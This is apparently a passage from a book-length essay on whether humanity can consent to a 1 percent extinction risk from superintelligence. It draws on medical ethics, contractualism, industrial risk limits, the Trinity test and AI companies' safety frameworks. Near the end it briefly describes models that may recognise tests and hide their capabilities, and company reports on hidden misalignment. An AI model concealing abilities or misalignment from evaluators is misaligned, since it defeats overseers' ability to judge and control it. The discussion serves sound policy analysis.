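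Agreement means little unless people know what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how medicine gave up the idea that the doctor knows best and put patients in charge of their own care during the twentieth century. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, states that the voluntary consent of a research subject is "absolutely essential". Who gains and who loses also matters, because a person who will both enjoy the benefit and suffer the harm has good reason to weigh them carefully.

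The people who face a risk are often not the ones who benefit from it or decide whether to take it. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) recommends first identifying who has each of these roles, then looking for troubling combinations of roles.

| Risk | Who decides | Who gains | Who may die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing Everest | the climber | the climber | the climber |
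| The imaginary camp | the parent | mainly the child | the child |
| A polluting factory | the owner | owners and customers | the neighbours |
| Superintelligence | a few companies and governments | investors first, perhaps everyone later | everyone |

### What a parent may agree to

Parents may decide for young children because the children can't judge the danger themselves, and because parents have a duty to act for the children's good. Proxy consent is therefore more limited than consent for oneself. *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) concerned a woman who took her nine-year-old niece to sell religious magazines in the street. The US Supreme Court said in that case that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children.

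American rules on medical research set a more exact limit. Parents can normally enrol a healthy child in a study that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is no greater than that of daily life or a routine check-up. A parent could not agree to the camp under this rule, because its risk of death is more than 160 micromorts a day, compared with about 0.4 for an American child of camp age. If a study might help a sick child, the rules allow a larger risk, provided that the likely benefit justifies it and no other treatment offers a better balance, so a parent could agree to dangerous leukaemia treatment.

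So the parent refuses out of duty to the child, not just a dislike of risk. A mother who climbs Everest herself would still fail in that duty if she sent her daughter to the camp. This stricter standard applies to a technology only if whoever decides about it has a similar duty to the people it might kill.

### Nobody is humanity's parent

About 70 percent of living people are adults, who can speak for themselves and have not asked anyone to decide for them. An elected government has some authority to accept risks for its citizens, but the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, has only about 4 percent of the world's population. A company has no authority to accept risks for anyone outside it.

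Häggström considers it paternalistic to argue that people are confused about what they want and would welcome a much longer life once they had it. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject taking a 95 percent chance of killing everyone in order to give them longer lives. Parents can be paternalistic because they know their children and will have to face them later, but no executive has that relationship with eight billion strangers.

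Without a parent to decide for everyone, the ordinary conditions of consent apply, and most of them are not met. A miner can resign and a family living beside a nuclear plant can move, though perhaps with great difficulty, but nobody can move away from a danger to the whole planet. This matters a great deal if Starr was right that people tolerate far more risk when they choose it. People would not gain equally either. A shareholder in an AI company may become rich long before a farmer in Malawi sees any benefit, though both would die in an extinction. Häggström thinks that going ahead without democratic consent would be an injustice even if nobody died, because a successful launch would still transform jobs and most other parts of life.

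We also cannot ask people who have not been born. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) argues that appeals to the consent of future generations are confused, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit. Extinction makes the difficulty worse, because if the gamble fails, future people will never exist to object that nobody asked them. Parfit's argument may still give us a strong reason to care whether they exist, but that reason does not depend on consent.

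### What a developer gains and risks

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees expects to make $100 billion from a system that carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Of the 80 million expected deaths, 50 are among the company's staff. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million a life, those 50 deaths count as a loss of $710 million. If the company counted only its own profits and staff, the gain would be about 140 times the loss.

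Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and the usual remedies are taxes, fines and lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit can make companies more careful about smaller accidents, but nobody could sue over an extinction because there would be no courts or plaintiffs left.

Unlike the owner of a polluting factory, who can live upwind, the chief executive of an AI company faces the same 1 percent risk as everyone else, and so do the chief executive's children. This is a safeguard, but a limited one, because people who stand to gain more will accept more danger. By the break-even formula used earlier, someone whose life would become twice as good if the project succeeded should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, while someone whose life would improve by half a percent should accept no more than about half a percent. The two could agree about all the facts and still disagree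 about whether to accept a 1 percent risk, and at present the person with more to gain decides.

Häggström points out that Amodei and Altman both signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023, and that Altman had described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", so ignorance doesn't explain the decision to continue. He admits that guessing at other people's psychology can be unfair, but suggests that commercial pressure and a macho confidence in their own engineers play a part. The other motives he proposes are the beliefs that somebody else will build the technology anyway and that humanity will be safer if one's own company builds it first.

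### Someone else would build it anyway

This argument has a long history in the industry. Häggström recounts that DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Each group could sincerely believe that it would be more careful than its rivals, but acting on that belief increased the number of companies from one to four.

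Whether the argument works depends on how the companies' risks combine. If two companies each release a system with an independent 1 percent risk of extinction, the combined risk is 1.99 percent. If one withdraws, the risk falls to 1 percent. Each company that stays is therefore responsible for adding about 1 percentage point of risk, whatever its rival does.

The argument is more persuasive if the first superintelligence determines what happens to everyone. Suppose a careful company's system would carry a 1 percent risk and a careless rival's would carry 5 percent, and each has an even chance of finishing first. The total risk is 3 percent, and it rises to 5 percent if the careful company leaves. But competition may make both companies hurry. If it raises their risks to 3 and 8 percent, the total is 5.5 percent, which is higher than the 5 percent everyone would have faced if the careful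 company had never entered the race.

A company that actually lowers the total risk needs permission less. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without asking, because waiting would be more dangerous and the patient would presumably agree. This exception does not easily cover a surgeon who helped cause the emergency, or one whose patient is awake and able to answer. A company that relies on this argument also has a reason to support any agreement that would stop all the companies together. If it says it is racing only because others are, but opposes such an agreement, its excuse is hard to believe.

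Häggström compares companies that follow this reasoning to players who always betray their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both would do better by cooperating. He adds that a motive can explain behaviour without excusing it. He also finds the argument that China would go ahead regardless unconvincing, because he thinks China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than America's to destroy the world.

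### A veto for everyone

Doctors respect consent by giving each patient a veto. It is hard to do the same for everyone on the planet. If only one person in a million objected to a new technology, there would still be 8,000 vetoes. On this problem Häggström draws on Hansson, who argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't work outside the clinic. If everyone affected by a project had a veto, nearly all large projects would be impossible. Hansson thought it wrong to use the term "informed consent" for any weaker arrangement, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

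*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes what would happen if each of us could veto any risk that others impose on us. You could forbid me to drive in your town because I might run you over, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal because the smoke might make me ill. We would all block one another in what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates".

A veto also doesn't reliably support the camp comparison. A child who stays at home is safe, so vetoing the camp avoids the danger. But if Bostrom is right that many people will die without superintelligence, a patient with incurable cancer could also veto a pause. A rule that lets anyone refuse a risk forbids every option when each one puts somebody's life at risk.

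### How small a risk can violate a right?

A less demanding approach starts from the right not to be killed. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a classic defence of individual rights and a minimal state, Nozick (1974) asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights counts as a violation. Counting every chance would forbid driving, but counting only chances above some limit requires a justification for the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why Nozick thought a theory of rights could not supply one. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and a theory with no minimum size for a harm can't easily explain why there should be a minimum probability.

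We can't determine from the right not to be killed whether a 1 percent risk of death is too high. Most people who believe in that right would think 1 percent far above any sensible limit for a stranger to impose, but they would be basing that judgment on something else, such as the risks regulators allow or the risks people commonly impose on one another.

Nozick also considered allowing people to cross others' boundaries if they paid full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. But he saw that some acts would frighten everyone even if victims could count on being paid, and he took this general fear as a reason to prohibit them. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

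A developer could instead pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At the American value of a statistical life, a 1 percent risk would cost $142,000 per person, or about $1.1 quadrillion in total, roughly ten times the world's annual economic output. People in poorer countries would probably accept less, but no company could afford even a hundredth of the bill. The only realistic payment is a share in the benefits if the technology works. That might be worth a great deal to survivors, but it is not consent, because nobody can avoid the danger by refusing the payment.

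Nozick also thought that we can owe people compensation when we prohibit something they do. If we forbid people with epilepsy to drive because they might hurt us, we owe them something for the disadvantage, such as the cost of taxis. He did not think we owe anything to someone we stop from playing Russian roulette on others against their will. A developer forced to stop building superintelligence would have no better claim, since building it is not an ordinary part of life. But if a society banned the technology for its own safety, sick people who might have lived longer with it could reasonably ask that society to spend more on other medical research.

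### Vaccinating a million children

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed another way to respect individuals without giving each of them a veto. In his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and the objection is unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Because objections are compared one person at a time rather than added together, a million people's headaches cannot outweigh one person's death.

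Contractualists disagree about which complaints count when an act is risky. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, while ex post contractualists consider how people actually end up. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) and *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) both explain the difference with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick.

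A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of staying perfectly healthy, but if it fails, the child dies. The risks are independent, and nobody can tell in advance which children the vaccine will fail. Each child's risk of death is 1,000 micromorts, a tenth of the camp's, and about 1,000 children will die.

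Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The prospects are then

safe vaccine: 8

risky vaccine: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

The risky vaccine gives every child better prospects, so Frick, who defends the ex ante version, would choose it. If a child dies, we can tell the parents that we did what was best for that child when we had to choose. Under the ex post version, we should choose the safe vaccine, because the risky one is practically certain to kill some children, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one left with a paralysed leg.

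Most people would choose the risky vaccine, and real vaccination programmes accept a very small number of deaths from side effects. The ex post version seems too strict, since it might also rule out aviation and bridge building. Scanlon originally defended this version but later changed his mind.

Judging by prospects alone causes other problems. On Rüger's numbers, the risky vaccine would still be the better choice if it killed 19 percent of the children, which few parents would accept for the sake of a leg. Scanlon's original worry was about a rule that picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might have better prospects under such a rule, because medicine would improve and each person's chance of being picked would be tiny, but it would still be monstrous to force the people picked to take part.

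The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau gives an example that also involves a 1 percent risk. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one hidden mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, and the explosion would hurt its victim ten times as much as pneumonia would hurt you. Each labourer has a 1 percent chance of hitting the mine, so each one's expected harm is only a tenth of yours. If only each person's expected harm matters, you are permitted to leave the mine in place, even though one of the labourers is certain to be seriously injured.

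Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions by counting both the harm people actually suffer and the risks they live with. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante version also reaches the wrong conclusion about compensation for victims of useful but risky practices. If a risk was fair to everyone beforehand, it is hard to say what the people it harms are owed afterwards.

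### The same tests for superintelligence

With the vaccine and the mine, we know that somebody will suffer, just not who. But a shared 1 percent risk of extinction has a 99 percent chance of harming no one. Defenders of the ex post version then have to decide how much a complaint counts if it will probably never arise. If it counts in full, we are never allowed to do anything that might kill someone. If we weight it by its probability, the ex post version gives nearly the same answer as the ex ante one. The dispute between contractualists therefore matters much less for extinction than for vaccines.

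The more important question is whose prospects are worst. Suppose we can launch a superintelligence now at a 1 percent risk of extinction, or wait a year while researchers cut the risk by a tenth. Suppose also that a safe launch would benefit everyone who lived to see it. The table shows three people's chances of surviving to enjoy it. The first two are based on American death rates for 2024.

| Person | Launch now, 1% risk | Wait a year | Launch now, 20% risk | Wait a year |
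|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-year-old | 99% | 99.1% | 80% | 82.0% |
| An 80-year-old | 99% | 94.5% | 80% | 78.2% |
| A patient who will die within the year | 99% | 0 | 80% | 0 |

At a 1 percent risk, the 80-year-old's complaint against waiting is about 50 times as strong as the child's complaint against an immediate launch. At 20 percent, the child's complaint is slightly stronger. But the dying patient has by far the strongest complaint in both cases. Contractualism is meant to protect individuals from the majority, and it doesn't add up different people's complaints. Two billion children with a small complaint each therefore can't outweigh this one patient, and the decision would be left to whoever is closest to death.

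Few contractualists would accept this, and they have a good reply. If the launch fails, the people responsible will have killed the child, whereas a patient who dies during a delay dies of a disease. Most of us think our right not to be killed is stronger than our right to be rescued by dangerous means. We don't let surgeons endanger a ward full of healthy children to save one patient, even if the risk to each child is small. This distinction supports the camp comparison better than the contractualist tests do, though it becomes less convincing as the risk to each child gets smaller.

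Contractualism also gives little support to arguments that rely on future generations. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that whether we consider prospects or outcomes, efforts to protect people in the very far future from catastrophe usually rest on extremely weak individual claims. Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future people leads to enormous totals only if those claims are added together, which contractualists refuse to do.

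### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to face risks from other people's actions, instead of looking for a single act of consent. He then asks when something else can override this right, and answers by testing and correcting a series of rules.

An action isn't justified just because its total benefits exceed its total risks. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in a repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths instead of 10, but the managers might reasonably refuse to sacrifice him.

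Requiring every risk to benefit the person who faces it would be too strict, because I gain nothing when a stranger drives past my house. But I do gain from a system in which we may both drive. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks, as when each of us lives near a factory that makes something only the other uses. He also requires the system to be fair, because otherwise it could leave dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. A risk is therefore acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person who faces it.

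This exchange of risks explains why people accept cars, power stations and ordinary software without formally agreeing to the risks. Superintelligence is harder to fit into such a system. A driver who endangers me accepts a similar danger from me, but hardly anyone who faces the risk from an AI company could impose a comparable risk in return. The exchange also takes time. I accept the risk from your factory this year because I expect to benefit from other people's risky activities in later years, and extinction would end all such exchanges.

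A developer could make the gamble fairer by promising everyone a large share of the profits and cheap access to any new medicine. But sharing the benefits doesn't settle whether the system works to each person's advantage, because Hansson doesn't say what to compare it with. The gamble might be good for nearly everyone compared with never having superintelligence, but bad for most people under 40 compared with a safer launch twenty years later. His rule still improves the question, because a company would have to explain why it may expose a particular person to the risk, and it couldn't cite benefits for somebody else as the reason.

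### Asking the whole world

If individual consent is impossible, people might still consent collectively. In 2025, Häggström called for elections with campaigns centred on the risks of AI and voters who were well informed about them. He judged that neither condition was met at the time. In 2026, he went further and said that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He agreed that requiring unanimity would amount to a ban, which he thought might be too much.

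No institution could hold such a vote today. In the United Nations General Assembly each country has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The less populous half of the member states has less than a tenth of the world's population. Many governments also don't hold free elections.

Even after a perfect vote in which 60 percent of people accepted the risk, the other 3.2 billion would face it against their will. Many constitutions let majorities set taxes but forbid them to decide who may be killed. A vote would also leave out children, who have the most years to lose. If older people have more reason to want the technology soon, as Bostrom's model implies, an electorate of adults would accept a higher risk than the whole population would.

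People usually reply that nobody voted on earlier technologies either. One reader of Häggström's essay told him that most decisions in history were made without anyone's consent, and that this one would probably be no different, though consent was worth fighting for. The first nuclear test is the clearest example. The physicists' written report on whether it could ignite the atmosphere ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Igniting the atmosphere would have killed billions of people, and almost none of them knew that the test was going to happen.

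That is a precedent for deciding in secret during a war, but it doesn't show that the decision was right. Some countries have voted on dangerous technologies. In 1978 Austria held a referendum on whether to start up its first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf on the Danube. Just over 50 percent voted no, and the plant never opened. But Austria's neighbours went on to run reactors near its borders, so the vote spared Austrians only part of the danger. A country that voted against superintelligence would have the same problem on a larger scale, because other countries could still build it.

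The Austrian vote also came after the money had been spent. Hansson objects that informed consent asks people to accept or reject a plan somebody else has made, when they should help shape the alternatives. For superintelligence, this would mean asking the public early how fast companies should develop it, who should control it, and how to share the benefits. A vote held once the system was ready to launch would come after most of these choices had been made.

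### What surveys have asked

Opinion polls are the nearest thing we have to a vote, but pollsters mostly ask how likely a disaster is or what governments should do, not how much risk people would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters, held between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27 percent said extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of the two issues most important to them.

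The title goes too far in suggesting that a quarter of voters don't mind. People often give low priority to a problem they feel unable to influence, or one that seems less immediate than next month's rent. Treating their silence as acceptance would repeat Starr's mistake of assuming that people approve of every danger they live with. Many of the 27 percent may also have been expressing only a general dislike of AI. The answers don't show what risk these voters would take for a cure for cancer.

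An autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, comes closer. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. These answers clearly support putting the burden of proof on developers. "Proven safe" sounds like no risk, but people who approve of it may regard a risk of one in a million as safe enough. They also may not have thought about the harm a long delay could do.

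The public's consent may not be well informed. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, without mentioning AI. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they name AI, robots or computers. By this measure, 34 percent of the American public are aware. The true share is probably higher, because someone may know about the danger from AI but think that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely to cause extinction.

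Häggström admits that he has only anecdotal evidence for his view that ordinary people would reject even a 1 percent risk. The reader who wrote to him would accept 1 percent without hesitation, would seriously consider 20 percent, and warned him not to take the result of a referendum for granted. A survey to find out who is right would have to describe the benefits and say what would happen if people refused, including whether a safer launch might be possible later. It would also have to give the risk in more than one form, since the format can change people's answers so much that someone who rejects "1 percent" might accept "1 in 100".

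## What limits have been set or proposed for technologies that could kill everyone?

A limit on each person's risk doesn't limit how many people a single accident can kill. A chemical plant can keep every neighbour's risk below 1 in 10,000 a year and still be able to kill thousands of people in one night. Some regulators have therefore set separate limits for large disasters. They did not have human extinction in mind, but we can work out what their method would imply for it.

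### From fifty deaths to eight billion

Engineers plot the danger from a plant as an FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Both axes are logarithmic. A plant might have an accident that kills at least one person once every 100 years, at least ten once every 5,000 years, and at least 100 once every million years. The regulator draws a straight line on the same chart, and the plant fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere.

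In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives one point on such a line. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts usually draw the rest of the line so that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times as rare:

*F* = 0.01/*N*

For 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year. For 8 billion deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 billion a year, or one extinction in a period nearly 60 times the age of the universe. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would be 8 billion times that limit.

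This number is extrapolated from a figure that the executive based on the risk people had tolerated from industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, so it should not be called the British limit on extinction. So far from the starting point, a small change in the slope of the line makes an enormous difference. Dutch guidelines long required an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times as rare, starting from 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths. The Dutch line is 100 times stricter than the British one at ten deaths and 80 billion times stricter at 8 billion deaths. Hong Kong's guidelines avoid the problem by ending the sloping line at 1,000 deaths and ruling out anything larger unless its chance is below one in a billion a year.

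The natural risk from asteroids also fails the extended British test. Toby Ord estimates it at 1 in a million per century, which is 8,000 times the limit. A regulator could apply the limit only to dangers that people add, but then a technology with a minute risk of extinction would fail even if it removed a larger natural risk, because the chart counts the deaths a technology might cause and not those it might prevent.

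### Did anyone set a limit before the first nuclear test?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley, California, whether an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and set the atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project. Hans Bethe soon found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions, but some worry persisted. Just before the Trinity test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

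The physicists compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always larger. The report on this calculation, which ends by calling for further work, is dated August 1946, more than a year after the test.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this in 1976, insisting that nobody had ever calculated such a probability because ignition was impossible. No known wartime document contains the figure, so Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have misremembered.

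People still cite the limit of three in a million as a precedent, but it is less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant nearly 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more than 30,000 people on an average day. Someone who counted only people alive at the time, and believed the bomb would end the war a day sooner, could have accepted an even higher risk.

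Bethe's point is more useful for later cases. The physicists had a margin of safety rather than a probability, much as an engineer may show that a bridge can carry twice its expected load. A margin is better evidence than an invented probability as long as the calculation leaves nothing out. In 1954, weapon designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The force was 15 million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

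Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, called for further research, and released the model.

### The collider that might have killed 120 people on average

Particle physicists have published probabilities for this kind of catastrophe. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be here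 to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

One group, at the European laboratory CERN, concluded from this evidence that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this bound was far too weak to reassure anyone. With 6 billion people alive, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. The most conservative bound from the other group, which Brookhaven had appointed, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths.

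Kent then calculated that, to be consistent with existing radiation policy, the risk should be no higher than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, or six millionths of an expected death. This limit assumes that regulators place no value on future generations and give catastrophes no extra weight. Anyone who cares about future people would want a limit many times lower.

A risk "below 2 in 100 million" may be zero, because the figure is an upper bound and not an estimate. The Brookhaven group relied mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking that strangelets were harmless or impossible to make. Kent showed that the bounds from cosmic rays could not justify the experiment without those reasons. But his own limit is so low that no argument is reliable enough to show that a risk meets it.

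In 2012 a European Science Foundation study group recommended a more practical limit for a mission to bring rocks back from Mars. It said the chance of releasing even one unsterilised Martian particle on Earth should be below one in a million. Nobody can say how likely it is that Mars has life, or that this life would harm anything here, so the limit applies to the container, which engineers can drop, heat and test.

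### Two percent, or one in a million billion

Scott Aaronson's 2 percent limit for AI is far higher than any of these. In the 2023 blog post that introduced the "Faust parameter", he described the benefit as learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Wrong answers about the universe have never wiped anyone out, so his other reason for accepting the risk, protection from other dangers, is stronger.

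As long as Häggström thinks the present danger is well above any sensible limit, he can reasonably refuse to name one. A regulator would soon have to name one, because some systems would fall close to the limit and the companies would want to know whether their systems were allowed.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable risk | What it applies to | Compared with 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
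| Aaronson | 2% | AI development as a whole | twice as high |
| Compton, according to Buck | about 3 in a million | the atomic bomb | 3,300 times lower |
| Mars study group | 1 in a million | release of a particle, harmful or not | 10,000 times lower |
| British line, extended | 1 in 800 billion | one industrial site, per year | 8 billion times lower |
| Kent | 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | a collider, per year | 10 trillion times lower |

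Much of the difference between these limits comes from what people would lose by not going ahead. Compton feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and Aaronson fears that something else could kill humanity. The knowledge from a physics experiment can wait. If advanced AI can also wait, its limit should be much closer to Kent's than to Aaronson's.

### What AI companies promise instead

AI companies mostly avoid such figures. Their safety frameworks, which are public policies for managing catastrophic risks, rely on capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model must be able to do before the company takes stronger precautions.

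The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for automated research. A model reaches the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. These numbers are fairly exact, but they measure what AI can do rather than how dangerous it is.

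The policy recommends that once a model passes a threshold, its developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests or protections will be enough. It also admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise to do this regardless of its rivals, arguing that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Its firmest remaining commitment is to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument, but this applies only while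 it believes it has a significant lead, when a delay would do the least harm to its competitive position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works in a similar way. It tracks abilities in three areas, including biology and chemistry, that could lead to severe harm. In September 2026 the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become the first model to reach the framework's Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and prepared the model for release. Reaching a capability threshold thus triggers precautions, whereas the camp treats a 1 percent risk as a reason to refuse.

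OpenAI was by then already rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because a company can test whether a model has crossed them, for example by asking it to break into a computer. Häggström doubts the tests are good enough. No set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that recognises a test may also hide what it can do, so the test is useful only if the model is honest, which the company also needs to find out.

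### How low is "low"?

Companies also have to judge the danger that remains after their precautions, and they tend to describe it in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that hidden, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret.

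Such words cover a wide range. In American intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means between 5 and 20 percent, while the United Nations' climate panel uses it for anything up to 10 percent. If "very unlikely" means 10 percent here and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance that hidden misalignment exists and the precautions fail is 4 percent. If they mean 1 percent and 75 percent, it is 0.25 percent. The same two phrases can therefore give a figure above or below the camp's 1 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk, because a misaligned model might not be able to kill everyone or might not try.

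Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Because these labels are not numbers, readers can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

Outside reviewers have tested these verdicts. In May 2026 METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was "very low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the new claim about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not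 yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

That is a much weaker reassurance than the word "low" suggests, because it stops holding as the models improve. The review is also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, however, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

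Capability thresholds can also be disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, because of the progress it expected from future models. A threshold that counts expected progress relies on a forecast, as a probability does.

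### A rating of twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety policies of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each policy on 65 criteria, from zero for no evidence to 100 percent for the highest standard. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and the median was 18 percent.

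The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI's policy covers harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI sets a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion for misuse. But none of the twelve combines the size of the harm with a probability. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, an international guide for writers of safety standards defines risk by both. A company that promises to prevent thousands of deaths has not set a limit on risk unless it also states how high a probability of those deaths it would accept.

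Stelling and colleagues also found that no company documents a process for choosing its risk tolerance, and that almost none mentions asking outsiders or the public. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds because it considered them exploratory.

The scores measure what companies promise in the documents, not what they do, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. The raters work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the scoring. Even so, readers can check the finding about probabilities against the documents without relying on the scores.

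### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of several dangers, including loss of control, and decide in advance what level of each is acceptable. They must include a safety margin and may not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. But they may express the estimates in words, and they normally define acceptable risk through tiers of capability. The code sets no maximum probability, so each company proposes and justifies its own criteria.

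California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The British regulator's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it specifies a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law leaves companies and courts to decide what counts as material.

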